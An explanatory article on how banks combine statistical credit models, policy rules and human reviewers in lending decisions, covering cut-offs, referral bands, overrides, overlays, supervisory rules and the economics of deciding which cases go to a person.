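# How banks combine models, expert rules and human judgement in decisions

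## What is a hybrid decision process in a bank?

A hybrid decision process combines a statistical model, fixed rules and the judgement of bank staff. Banks use them to grant loans, stop suspicious payments, look for money laundering and work out how much to set aside for loans that will go bad. How much each part contributes varies widely. A bank may approve a credit card in seconds without anyone looking at the application, while a loan to a construction company can take weeks of discussion, in which staff consider the model's estimate alongside other information.

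### The three parts in one loan

In an invented example, a self-employed electrician asks her bank for a three-year loan of £10,000. The bank runs a model on her application form and her record from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment histories from lenders. A model is a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate. This one estimates her probability of default (PD), the chance that she will fail to repay within a stated period. Her PD is 6%, so the bank expects about six in a hundred applicants with her characteristics to default.

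Many models first produce a score, a number that ranks applicants by risk, and only then a PD. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, describes the classic version in *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter of its 2007 manual for credit card examiners. A table called the scorecard assigns points to each answer on the application form, such as years in the current job or whether the applicant owns or rents a home, and the points add up to the score. If high scores mean low risk, an applicant with 700 is a better prospect than one with 650, but how much better depends on the lender's own customers. To convert a score into a PD, the bank looks up how often past borrowers with that score defaulted and adjusts for differences between them and today's applicants.

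The bank's software also checks the application against policy rules, which are fixed if-then conditions written by the bank's experts. When a case meets a rule's condition, the bank declines, refers or limits it, whatever its score. Three of the rules could affect the electrician. The bank doesn't lend to people in bankruptcy, sends anyone with less than two years of self-employment to a loan officer, and caps monthly repayments at a third of income. She passes all three.

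The next component is the cut-off, the score or PD at which the automatic decision changes from approve to decline. To choose it, the bank weighs extra revenue against extra losses. If it earns £600 when a borrower repays a loan like this and loses £7,000 when one defaults, it breaks even where 600 × (1 − PD) = 7,000 × PD, at a PD of about 7.9%. Banks often count marketing and customer service costs too, and a cautious bank will set its cut-off below the break-even PD. Some banks also widen the cut-off into a range of results in which a person reviews the case. The FDIC manual calls this a cut-off band, though "referral band" is a clearer name. The electrician's bank automatically approves applications with a PD up to 4%, declines those above 8%, and refers everything in between. Her PD is 6%, so her application goes to a loan officer.

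The officer calls her and learns that her income fell last year because she broke her wrist and could not work for four months, and that she has signed contracts for most of the coming year. None of that was in the data. Knowledge about a borrower that is hard to record as data is called soft information. The officer offers her £8,000.

The model's strength is that it uses the record of thousands of earlier loans to weigh many small facts the same way for every applicant, at almost no cost per case. The FDIC manual calls well-designed models "usually more reliable than subjective or judgmental methods", but also warns that scores simplify the world and at best approximate risk. A model fitted to one group of borrowers can be badly wrong about another, which is why US supervisors told banks not to use models developed solely for prime customers on subprime ones.

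Rules suit matters that a bank does not want to leave to an estimate, such as legal prohibitions and lending limits. They also suit situations too rare or new for anyone to have data on, since an expert can write a rule in an afternoon. However, rules are crude near their cutoffs. A rule with a two-year cutoff for self-employment treats applicants with 23 and 25 months differently, though their risk is nearly the same.

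A person can ask a question, notice that a payslip looks odd, or consider a fact that the form has no box for. People are also slow and expensive, and two officers may disagree about the same file. An applicant who told a false story convincingly over the phone might also have got the £8,000, so the wrist example doesn't show that officers do better than the model on the cases they see. A bank would have to measure that.

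### Four points at which people shape the outcome

The loan officer is the visible person in this process, but other people also take part. Some act before the electrician fills in her form, and others may act after she has the money.

Human judgement first enters when people build the model and write the rules. They never meet the applicants, but their choices affect every one of them. They decide what counts as a "bad" loan. For prime borrowers, modellers commonly include accounts 90 days or more behind, but according to the FDIC manual, definitions differ among banks, and a bank's definition for scoring need not match the one it uses for writing off debt. They also pick the sample, normally at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. A bank sees repayment only for loans it granted, a problem known as selective labels, so modellers make assumptions about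 how the rejected applicants would have behaved. This step is called reject inference. Modellers then choose a few characteristics from a list of sometimes hundreds, and managers choose the cut-off. Even validation, the independent check on the finished model, requires "considerable subjective business judgment", according to the manual.

The second point is the decision on referred cases, as in the electrician's telephone call. The bank has deliberately left this decision to a person.

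An override, by contrast, is an authorised person's decision to depart from the result the model has already produced on one case. If the electrician's PD had been 9%, the system would have declined her, but a manager with the right authority might have approved her anyway. Bankers call this a low-side override, the approval of an applicant who failed the score cut-off. A high-side override is the rejection of an applicant who passed. Under the FDIC manual, examiners should expect management to review how overridden loans perform.

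Finally, people can use judgement to adjust a model's results for a whole portfolio or segment, which is called an overlay. Suppose the bank's economists think that rising energy prices will hurt small contractors, but the model uses data from calmer years. The bank might raise the PD of every loan to a tradesperson by a quarter when it calculates its provisions, the money it sets aside for expected losses. The electrician's PD in the accounts would rise from 6% to 7.5%, but her loan would stay the same and she would not hear about the adjustment.

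In June, the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026), which sets common standards for bank supervision in the EU, said that banks' overlays partly reflected the possible effects of events in the Middle East on loan quality and credit demand. Direct lending to the region was limited, and the EBA was concerned about second-round effects, especially through energy-intensive industries. Supervisors also monitor the size of overlays. In the spring round of its *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026), which 85 banks answered, the EBA asked what proportion of total expected credit losses banks recognise through overlays.

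Given these four points, it is more useful to ask how a person was involved in a particular result, and what that person could have done about it, than to ask only whether a human was involved. A bank could answer yes to the latter even for an entirely automatic decline, since people chose the data, the definition of a bad loan and the cut-off.

### In the loop and on the loop

People now usually describe a hybrid decision process using two phrases from engineering. On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gave its examiners a framework that uses both. The OCC's bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), takes its title from the term the US government now uses for artificial intelligence under a recent executive order. The term does not imply superhuman ability.

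According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, a human is in the loop when somebody has to check and approve the system's result or proposed step before it takes effect. A human is on the loop when the system runs by itself under "active monitoring with authority and practical ability to intervene". The loan officer who rang the electrician was in the loop, because no money could move until he or she agreed. The standard example of a human on the loop is card fraud. A bank has a fraction of a second to block a suspicious payment, so nobody can approve each block. Staff instead watch how many payments the system is stopping and switch off a rule that has started to catch honest customers.

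The second definition depends mainly on the words "practical ability". An employee who reads a monthly report on automatic approvals, after the borrowers have spent the money, monitors the system in some sense but can do nothing about those loans. Under the OCC's wording, the employee is hardly on the loop for them, though he or she may be for next month's loans.

The framework creates no requirements, so neither phrase sets a standard that banks must meet. OCC (2026) says in a footnote that the framework applies mainly to generative AI, which produces text and other content, and to agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Ordinary credit models stay under separate guidance, but the two definitions fit a scorecard as well as they fit a chatbot.

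Having a person in the loop also does not prove that the person controls the decision. In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, questioned whether reviewing individual outputs is a good way to manage generative AI. According to Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, they thought it more important for a firm to assign responsibility for the whole process. Their doubts concerned generative systems, where one employee may have to review a large volume of fluent text, and do not necessarily apply to a loan officer who reviews a few referred files a day.

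### From the loan officer to the agent

For much of the twentieth century, loan officers made lending decisions by applying the bank's rules of thumb to what they knew or could find out about the applicant. Statistical scoring spread among lenders from the late 1950s, and its best-known seller was the American company Fair, Isaac. By 2007, the FDIC described scoring as extensively used across credit card lending, from choosing who would receive offers to collecting overdue debts. Fair, Isaac's FICO scores, which US lenders buy through the credit bureaus, ranked consumers by how likely they were to fall seriously behind on payments within 24 months.

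With a scorecard, someone still had to read the score and act on it. Automated underwriting removed that step by combining the score, rules and cut-off in software that returns a decision or a referral. In the United States, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac brought such systems into wide use from the mid-1990s. Card lenders also automated how they managed accounts after approval. The FDIC manual describes software that adjusts credit limits and collection tactics for each account, and that tests a "challenger" strategy on some accounts while the existing "champion" strategy runs on the rest.

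Machine learning then changed the model itself. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that gradient boosting was the most common type of model, accounting for 32% of all reported uses of AI. Gradient boosting builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It can pick up combinations of facts that a table of points misses, but it is much harder to read. An officer could check a scorecard by hand, but with hundreds of trees, staff depend on secondary methods that estimate how much each input contributed. Of the firms using AI, 81% used some method of this kind. Even so, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because they had bought it from someone else. This matters at every later step where a person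 is supposed to question the result.

The newest step is towards agents, systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal. The FCA's *The Mills Review* of July 2026 says firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. Banks still use methods from the earlier stages. A single bank can use a points-based scorecard for credit cards, boosted trees for fraud and a committee for large business loans.

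### How much is automatic

The EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 92% of EU banks use AI in some form and the other 8% are testing or discussing it. It lists credit scoring and fraud detection among the uses. The 92% figure is a poor guide to who makes the decisions, because a bank that uses AI only to write meeting minutes also counts towards it.

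In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning the system made a range of decisions alone but was designed to bring in a person for critical or ambiguous ones, as a referral band does. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

The next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), appeared on 26 October 2026 and asked about agents in particular. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the answers of the 105 firms that completed the full survey:

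| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The rows overlap, because one firm can have several kinds of agent. The last row represents about two firms. No more than 9% of firms were using agents, or planned to in the coming year, for sensitive steps such as initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers.

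Adoption figures look higher worldwide. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 52% of financial firms were adopting agents, though more than half of those firms were still in pilots. It also found that 54% had AI for credit risk modelling at least at the pilot stage, and 57% had it for fraud detection. The sample included 203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions, so it leans towards the keenest adopters. Of the firms surveyed, 55% named the loss of human oversight as a leading risk.

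All of these surveys count firms or uses of AI, not decisions. A fraud system can decide on millions of payments a day and still count as one use, the same as a tool that helps an analyst with a dozen corporate loans a year. The surveys may also miss older automation, since a firm could reasonably leave a points-based scorecard out of its answers about AI, even if that scorecard approves most of its credit cards without human review. The share of consumer credit decisions made without a person looking at the application could therefore be much higher than the 2% figure for full autonomy.

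## How does a loan application pass through rules, a model and a person?

Most loans pass through more steps than the electrician's application, which went through a model, three rules and one phone call. Somebody enters the applicant's data and somebody checks it. Software applies the policy rules, calculates the bank's own rating, adds a score from a credit bureau and compares the result with the cut-offs. If the case falls in the referral band, a person reviews it, and for some loans a second person has to agree. Larger loans need a more senior approver.

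Banks publish little about how they arrange these steps, so much of what outsiders know comes from interviews. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) is based on 13 interviews with 19 experts on consumer lending in Germany, covering loans of up to about €1 million. Ten worked for lenders, in jobs including management, customer advice, auditing and IT. The other nine included debt counsellors, lawyers, researchers, staff of the financial supervisor BaFin and staff of Schufa, the credit bureau that German lenders usually use. The researchers coded the transcripts and mapped the people and systems that contribute to a decision.

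The researchers did not observe decisions or compare them with repayment records, so the study is better evidence of how staff understand the process than of how well it works. It also relies on few interviewees. *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (2025), the longer German report by Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, lists four people from one bank, HypoVereinsbank, and four from Schufa. One HypoVereinsbank adviser supplied most of the study's memorable cases.

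### From the form to the score

An applicant can apply online, in a branch or through an independent adviser. The experts often named mistakes in the form as an obstacle to getting a loan. Front-desk staff catch some of these mistakes and notice facts that the form has no field for. The HypoVereinsbank adviser complained that online forms often lack a free-text box, so accurate data can still leave out something important.

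Someone then has to verify the data, because a model treats a false salary the same way as a true one. Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from US lenders, supplies them with Desktop Underwriter (DU), software that returns a recommendation on each loan. Fannie Mae's *Accuracy of DU Data, DU Tolerances, and Errors in the Credit Report* (2019) requires the data a lender submits to match the loan as it closed, including the sale price and the appraised value, and requires the lender to review the documents that verify the figures.

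Next, the bank usually applies its policy rules, or at least those that can reject an application outright, so that it doesn't pay for a bureau report on someone who is 17 or bankrupt. Other rules send the case to a person, as the electrician's bank did with anyone who had been self-employed for less than two years. In the lending process that Züger and colleagues describe, managers set the rules and IT staff put them into the system, so the employee who tells a customer about a rejection may have had no say in the rule behind it.

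If the application has not been rejected, the bank estimates the risk. German lenders combine an internal rating with a score from the credit bureau Schufa. The internal rating uses the bank's own data, such as income, spending and past account transactions. The Schufa score reflects missed payments and the number of credit cards and current loans, and some of its data comes from outside firms such as mobile phone companies. BaFin's *MaRisk* (2026), the supervisor's minimum standards for risk management, does not allow a bank to rely only on outside assessments of a borrower. The bank must form its own judgement and use its own information, which is easier when the applicant's salary has been paid into an account there for years than when the applicant is new to the bank.

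Since this year's revision, these standards no longer cover the significant banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin's 9th revision of the MaRisk* (2026), though some may keep applying parts of them voluntarily. The EBA's lending guidelines also deal with automated models in credit decisions.

Some banks use other measures alongside the PD. In *An approach to integrate generative artificial intelligence into automated credit decision-making processes*, Quirini, Guerra and Mariani describe a system for household loans that combines a default score with a measure of affordability, yes-or-no rules about the applicant's past behaviour and a forecast of the loan's profit. Quirini works for the Italian bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena, and Guerra and Mariani work for Experian, a credit bureau. In their example, the instalments would take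 33% of the applicant's income and the bank would expect to lose €640, so the application fails on both affordability and profit. A bank using this system can refuse an applicant who is likely to repay if the loan would earn too little to cover its costs.

### Three applicants at the cut-offs

Suppose another bank automatically approves loans when the PD is below 9.3%, declines them when it is above 16.7% and refers everything in between. Both thresholds depend on the bank's gains, losses and costs, but we will take them as given for now. Three people each ask for £12,000.

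| Applicant | PD | Policy rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | Passes all | Automatic approval |
| B | 12% | Passes all | A loan officer decides |
| C | 3% | Has not proved income | On hold until C sends proof |

A gets the money without any employee reading the application. About four in a hundred such borrowers will default. The bank accepts these defaults because it expects reviewing all hundred applications to cost more than it would save.

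B falls in the referral band. Of a hundred applicants like B, the bank expects 88 to repay, so refusing them all would turn away mostly good customers. The loan officer has to find information the model lacks, such as a job that has just ended or a debt that B is about to pay off. If the officer only rereads the data behind the score, the review costs money and adds little to the decision.

C has the lowest PD of the three but still has to wait, because the model calculated the 3% from C's stated income and the rule is there to check that income. Say C entered £3,500 a month and has debt payments of £700, or 20% of income. If the payslips show only £2,000, the same payments take 35% of income, and the model might return a PD of 11%. C would then join B in the referral band. If the payslips confirm £3,500, C gets automatic approval.

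The bank also needs a convention for cases where a rule and the score lead to different results, and here it uses the stricter result. If it used the more lenient one, an applicant could get a loan by typing in a high enough salary.

### Referral and the second approval

In the German study, the software shows its recommendation as a traffic light. Green means staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should decline it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, so the front-desk employee passes the case to a risk analyst, who reviews it individually. Bankers call this the "four-eyes" principle because two people look at the case.

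Züger and colleagues report that front-desk staff have practically no discretion when an application is rated green or red. On yellow, they can add their own recommendation, but the analyst need not follow it. They can look up the score behind the colour but seldom do. A red case is reviewed again only if an employee spots an exception or the customer insists. For most applications, then, front-desk staff pass on a result, and EU law can treat a decision that draws so strongly on a score as automated, as the Court of Justice held in a case about Schufa.

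Risk analysts have much more freedom. They have the whole file, typically decide one or two cases a day, and may approve an applicant with a poor rating or refuse one with a good rating. An expert in credit risk management insisted that people make the final decision. That fits the yellow cases, but there cannot be very many of them. At one or two cases a day each, a hundred analysts would decide about 33,000 cases in a year of 220 working days, and a large consumer lender can receive many times that number of applications.

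For larger loans in Germany, the financial supervisor BaFin requires the second approval. One vote in favour must come from the sales side (*Markt*) and one from the back office (*Marktfolge*). The back office need not repeat the sales side's work, but it must have access to all the important documents and check at least that the decision makes sense and that the amount and form of the loan are defensible. If the votes differ, the bank must decline the loan or pass it to a higher level. A credit committee's voting rules must not allow other members to outvote the back office.

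One vote is enough for loans that the bank classes as insignificant in terms of risk, which usually include standard consumer loans. Each bank sets its own threshold. German lenders commonly set it at around €1 million, so Züger and colleagues limited their study to smaller loans.

A second reviewer adds more when their mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's. Suppose each reviewer misses one bad loan in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one bad loan in twenty-five, but if the second reviewer just trusts the first, both will miss one in five. A mistyped income on the form can also mislead them both.

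Banks also limit what each person may approve. BaFin expects these powers to reflect the size and complexity of the loan and the type and risk of the borrower. A bank must name the products, segments and limits for which it allows automated decisions. In a hypothetical scheme, the software may approve loans of up to £25,000, a loan officer up to £50,000, a regional manager up to £250,000, and a committee anything larger. B's £12,000 application stays with the loan officer. If B wanted £200,000 at the same PD, the officer could only prepare the case for the regional manager.

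The standards also let a director of a German bank approve loans alone within a personal limit, but if the decision departs from the two votes, the bank has to highlight it in its risk report. Loans to the bank's own employees have no sales side, so another department, such as human resources, takes part instead. Before the bank pays out any loan, it has to check that the right person approved it and that the borrower has met the conditions in the contract.

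### What staff add, and what sways them

Züger and colleagues sort what staff contribute into roles, starting from a list of nine by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. Front-desk employees act mainly as an interface, helping customers describe their finances in the form's terms, and they also correct errors. Analysts have a "resilience" role, which in the original list means taking over when a system fails. Züger and colleagues widen this role to include yellow lights, which are planned handovers. They also add a role for handling special cases.

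The HypoVereinsbank adviser gave the example of a man who had accepted severance pay from his employer shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months, and the severance pay was enough for him and his partner to live on until then. Because he had no current income, the rating system would always return a negative recommendation. An employee could see that the gap was short and already covered. The adviser also recalled a home loan to parents on parental leave, which a colleague agreed to process by hand.

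These cases are good evidence that the forms have gaps, but weaker evidence that only a person can fill them. The couple's position depends on a start date, a sum of money and their monthly spending, and a form could ask for all three. If they spend €3,000 a month, they need €30,000. People would still be useful in situations that no form anticipates. The study also has no repayment records, so it cannot show whether loans that staff granted by hand turned out better or worse than the rest.

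Discretion can also hurt applicants. The same adviser described colleagues in the credit department who opposed a loan because the bank had once had a default in the customer's industry. A financial researcher heard a lender's representative say at a conference that the bank would turn down even a consumer loan that otherwise looked fine if the employee had a bad gut feeling. One default is little evidence about an industry, and other people can't easily check a gut feeling.

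Some staff also misunderstood the system and called it AI, while managers explained that it applied fixed rules and did not use machine learning. An employee can question a red light from a rule-based system by looking up the condition that triggered it and comparing that condition with the customer's situation. Employees who think the software has learned from thousands of past borrowers have less reason to try. The process still involves statistics, because the Schufa score has a large influence on the recommendation.

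Understanding the system is one of seven factors that, according to Züger and colleagues, directly affect the decisions of front-desk staff and analysts:

| Factor | How it can affect a decision |
|---|---|
| Contact with the applicant (front desk only) | Staff can prevent mistakes in the form and notice exceptions |
| Room for discretion (analysts only) | An analyst can assess the case afresh or mostly follow the recommendation |
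| Understanding of the system | Staff who know its limits can question its results |
| Incentives | Rewards for lending volume encourage risk, and rewards for accurate forecasts encourage caution |
| Treatment of errors | Staff who fear punishment may take longer and depart less often from the recommendation |
| Experience | Experienced staff work faster, but routine can make them careless or biased |
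| View of their own job | Staff who trust their own expertise may depart more often from the recommendation |

Another seven concern the technology: the data, the design of the screens, supervision of the system, whether it uses rules or statistics, its ability to pass on special cases, the complexity of the decision, and how the bank handles the system's errors. Outside pressures also play a part, such as the law, the bank's business strategy and a shortage of skilled staff. The researchers did not measure the strength of any of these effects, so a bank could use the list as a checklist but not as a ranking.

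Fear of punishment probably pushes staff to follow the system. If a loan defaults, an employee who followed a green light can cite the system in their defence, while one who got a red case approved can cite only their own judgement.

### Four ways to join rules to a model

A bank that uses both rules and a model has to decide how to connect them. Rules that run before the model remove applicants the bank would not lend to, whatever their probability of default. This takes little work and is easy to explain. However, the bank never scores these people, so it cannot tell how many of them the model would have accepted.

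After the model scores an applicant, rules limit what the bank does with the score. The bank may cap the loan, ask for proof of income, as it did with C, or decline an applicant whose PD was low enough for approval. Since the bank has the model's result and the rules' results for each applicant, it can count how often each rule stops people with low PDs.

A bank can also turn a rule into an input to the model. If a rule refers everyone with less than two years of self-employment to a loan officer, modellers can replace it with a yes-or-no variable and estimate the variable's weight from past loans. In logistic regression, a standard method for building scorecards, a "yes" multiplies the odds of default, PD/(1 − PD), by a fixed number. If that number is 1.5, an applicant whose PD would otherwise be 6% goes from odds of 0.06/0.94, or 0.064, to odds of 0.096, which correspond to a PD of 8.7%.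 This is below the lower cut-off of 9.3%, so the bank still approves the loan. An applicant at 8% moves to 11.5%, which is between the cut-offs of 9.3% and 16.7%, so the application goes to a loan officer. The original rule would have referred both applicants.

This works only if the bank has lent to applicants with short self-employment before, because it needs their repayment data to estimate the 1.5. A legal prohibition should also stay a fixed rule, since a good score elsewhere on the form could otherwise outweigh it.

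Finally, experts can add rules that correct known errors of a model, using a method called ripple-down rules. An expert looks at a case that the model got wrong and writes a rule that gives the right result. The rule applies only where the model has given that particular wrong result, so it leaves other results alone. The software stores the case that prompted the rule and also tests the rule on past cases that the model got right. If the rule would change any of them, the expert adds conditions until it no longer does. When a rule itself turns out to be wrong for some later case, the expert attaches an exception to that rule alone. For the couple on severance pay, the result might look like this:

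```
No current income: decline
    except if a confirmed pension starts within 12 months
    and savings cover all spending until then: refer
        except if the savings are security for another debt: decline
```

Medical laboratories have used this method to interpret test results. It could be useful to a bank because an expert can fix a rare error in minutes, while a model might need many similar cases to learn the same correction. Anyone who reviews the decision later can also see which rule changed the result and which case led to that rule.

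In lending, though, it is hard to say what counts as an error. If applicant A defaults, the model was not necessarily wrong, because it predicted about four defaults among a hundred such people. An expert who writes a rule to explain every default will produce rules that fit old loans but fail on new ones. The bank can guard against this by testing the rules on loans the expert has not seen. It should also ask whether the reason for each rule would have made sense before the default. The expert also cannot tell which refusals were errors, because of selective labels: the bank does not see whether the people it refused would have repaid.

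### When rules conflict with the model or go stale

Fannie Mae's *Approve/Ineligible Recommendations* (2023) describes a separate Desktop Underwriter result for loans that meet the company's standards for credit risk but not its conditions for buying the loan. Such a loan may break a stated requirement, or it may meet every requirement but combine features that Fannie Mae does not currently want. Fannie Mae's *Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023) describes the result for loans whose risk is too high.

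If the result is "Approve/Ineligible", the lender checks the data and looks for information it has not yet entered. The borrower may be able to document more income or make a larger down payment, and the lender can then resubmit the loan. If the result stays the same, the lender may assess the loan by hand under certain conditions. It must also consider whether the reason for the ineligibility adds to the risk. Fannie Mae does not give these loans the waiver that releases lenders from some of their guarantees, so a lender that goes ahead carries more of the liability if something is wrong with the loan.

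A dishonest loan officer could keep changing the income on an application and resubmitting it until the software approves the loan. Desktop Underwriter therefore shows a warning after an unusually high number of resubmissions, according to Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*. The warning does not change the recommendation, so it helps only if somebody at the lender follows it up.

Other conflicts arise because a rule and the model both use the same fact. Suppose a bank caps debt payments at 35% of income. An applicant at 36% with a 3% probability of default fails the cap, although the model already accounts for those payments. If the cap is required by law, the bank has to keep it. If an expert introduced it to limit losses, the bank can check whether borrowers just below the cap default more often than the model predicts. If they don't, the case for the cap is weaker.

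Rules also go out of date. A minimum income of £20,000 excludes fewer people as wages rise, and a ban on lending to an industry can remain long after the crisis that prompted it. A bank can check whether a model is still accurate by comparing predicted and actual defaults, but it cannot do this for a rule that only declines people, because the rule makes no prediction. Unwritten rules, such as avoiding an industry because the credit department remembers one default there, are even harder to check.

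A bank is more likely to notice a rule that is too lenient than one that is too strict. When a lenient rule lets in bad loans, borrowers default and the losses appear in the accounts, but nothing alerts the bank when a strict rule keeps out good borrowers. As Züger and colleagues point out, a bank that rejects a whole group from the start never gets to correct its view of that group's risk.

A bank can test a rule by lending small sums to a random sample of people who fail only that rule. If it lends £1,000 each to 400 of them and 20 default, the default rate is 5%, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a rate so far below the 9.3% cut-off. The bank would lose at most £20,000 on the defaults, before counting interest from the other loans. Loans of £12,000 are harder to repay, so the result would not show whether the rule is right for them, but it would justify a larger test. A bank cannot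 do this with a rule that the law requires.

Quirini and colleagues suggest looking for patterns in the conflicts. In their design, a language model receives each decision, retrieves relevant passages from laws and the bank's policies, and checks whether the decision agrees with them. It does not change the decision, and if it cannot find suitable passages, it flags the case for human review. Repeated conflicts of the same kind would lead the bank to re-examine a rule's threshold or the inputs to a score. Quirini and colleagues have so far only proposed this feedback, and they do not report how often the language model finds real conflicts. The check would miss some outdated rules, because a decision that follows an outdated policy still agrees with that policy.

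## Which cases should be sent to a person?

The bank that dealt with applicants A, B and C automatically approved loans below a PD of 9.3% and declined them above 16.7%. These thresholds depend on what the bank earns on a good loan, what it loses on a bad one, what a review costs and how much a reviewer can find out.

### The cut-off

Suppose the bank earns £600 when a borrower repays and loses £5,400 when one defaults. If p is the applicant's probability of default (PD), approving a loan is profitable on average when 600 × (1 − p) exceeds 5,400 × p, which means p must be below 600/6,000, or 10%. Without reviewers, the bank would approve every applicant with a PD below 10% and decline everyone above it.

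The right cut-off, t, depends only on the ratio of the two amounts. It is the value at which t/(1 − t) equals the cost of declining a good borrower divided by the cost of approving a bad one. Here that ratio is a ninth, so the cut-off is 0.1. The computer scientist Charles Elkan set out this relation in 2001, and it can also be used to find the cost ratio that an existing cut-off implies. For example, *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), a paper that introduces a dataset for testing fraud controls, uses a model that flags applications with a fraud score above 5.1%. That threshold makes sense if a missed fraud costs about 19 times as much as a wrongly rejected customer. A manager who finds the implied ratio absurd should change the cut-off.

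### The referral band

A reviewer who could see the future would be worth most at a PD of exactly 10%. Below 10% the bank would approve the loan anyway, so the reviewer changes the result only by stopping a loan that would default. That saves £5,400 with probability p, the PD, so the review is worth £5,400 × p on average. Above 10% the bank would decline, so the reviewer changes the result only by approving a borrower who would repay, which is worth £600 × (1 − p) on average. Both formulas give £540 at a PD of 10%.

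Real reviewers find out much less. Say a review costs £50 and captures a tenth of the value of perfect information. Referral then pays in these two ranges:

```
Below the cut-off:  0.1 × 5,400 × p      > 50,  so p > 9.3%
Above the cut-off:  0.1 × 600 × (1 − p)  > 50,  so p < 16.7%
```

Most of this band lies above the 10% cut-off. The value of perfect information falls by £54 for each percentage point below 10%, because there are fewer defaults to catch, but by only £6 for each point above it, because most of the applicants would still repay. With these numbers, the bank uses its officers mainly to identify good borrowers whom it would otherwise decline. Without a review, it would decline Applicant B, whose PD is 12%.

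Of a hundred applicants like B, 88 would repay, and a bank that could identify them all would earn £52,800 by lending to them. An officer who approves 18 people who repay and one who defaults earns the bank £10,800 and loses it £5,400. The remaining £5,400 is just over a tenth of the possible £52,800. The hundred reviews cost £5,000, so the bank gains £400. If the officer had approved one more person who defaulted, the loans would have earned nothing overall and the bank would have lost the £5,000 it spent on reviews.

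More generally, if a review costs c and captures a share s of the value, the band runs from c/(5,400s) to 1 − c/(600s). Cost and skill affect the band only through the ratio c/s, and the band disappears when that ratio exceeds £540.

| Cost of a review | Share of value captured | Referral band |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | 5% | None |
| £60 | 10% | None |
| £50 | 10% | 9.3% to 16.7% |
| £40 | 10% | 7.4% to 33.3% |
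| £25 | 10% | 4.6% to 58.3% |
| £50 | 20% | 4.6% to 58.3% |

The width of the band depends heavily on the cost of a review and the size of the loan. Cutting the cost of a review from £50 to £40 more than triples the width, while at £60 no application is worth reviewing. If a larger loan made the gain and the loss both ten times larger and a review still cost £50, the band would run from 0.9% to 91.7%, and a person would see almost every application. Larger loans usually take longer to review, but the band still widens as long as the cost of a review grows more slowly than the loan. This is one reason banks automate credit card decisions and send large business loans to committees.

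The calculation assumes that the PDs are accurate, that every loan has the same gain and loss, and that the officer can only say yes or no. The electrician's officer instead offered her a smaller loan. The calculation also assumes that officers are equally good at spotting future defaulters and future repayers, though these may be different skills. If officers capture a tenth of the value above the cut-off but only a twentieth below it, reviewing an applicant with a PD below 10% is worth at most £27, and the bank should refer none of these applicants.

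The share s is the hardest of these inputs to measure because the bank sees repayment outcomes only for the people it lent to (the selective labels problem). To estimate s properly, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the people its officers declined.

### Borderline cases and unfamiliar ones

The distance between a PD and the cut-off doesn't show how reliable the PD is. Suppose two applicants both have a PD of 10%. The first resembles 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 1,000 defaulted, and the second resembles 20, of whom two defaulted. The typical chance error is about 0.3 percentage points in the first estimate and about 7 points in the second. A third applicant runs a kind of business that the bank has never lent to, and the model puts the PD at 2%. A bank that refers only cases with PDs near the cut-off would approve this loan without review, although the estimate is little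 more than an extrapolation.

Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if it comes from a lack of relevant data, and aleatoric if it would remain however many past cases the bank collected, because borrowers with identical records still turn out differently. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) argues that when a firm asks investigators to label cases to train a model, they should label only cases where the uncertainty is epistemic, since more data can reduce it.

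That advice is too strict for loan decisions. Aleatoric uncertainty can't be reduced using only the facts on record, but a loan officer can gather more facts. A telephone call revealed that the electrician had broken her wrist, which the bank could not have learned from any number of old application forms.

In the band calculation, the value of perfect information depends only on the PD, regardless of how much data the PD is based on. Unfamiliarity matters because it can change s, the share of that value a reviewer captures. An officer who knows the third applicant's trade may capture a lot, but one who has never seen such a business is extrapolating, as the model is, and might do worse.

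To decide which cases to send to a reviewer, a bank needs to estimate how well both the reviewer and the model would do on each kind of case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) makes this point with a medical example. If a model is poor at detecting an unusual type of melanoma that lacks pigment, but a doctor is even worse at it, the patient is better off with the uncertain model.

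### From the reject option to learning to defer

The engineer C. K. Chow analysed the basic version of this problem in 1970. His system could either classify a case or reject it, which means passing it on without an answer. In symbols, x stands for the recorded facts, y for the true outcome and h(x) for the model's prediction. The referral decision r(x) is 1 if the case goes to a person and 0 if it does not. An expression in square brackets equals 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false. With a fixed price c for each referral, the aim is to minimise the average of

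```
(1 − r(x)) × [h(x) ≠ y]  +  r(x) × c
```

The best policy is to refer a case when the model's chance of being wrong exceeds c. If c is 0.05, the system decides automatically only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. The referral band applies the same reasoning in pounds, so the bank refers an applicant when even the better automatic decision has an expected loss of more than £500 (the £50 review cost divided by a tenth).

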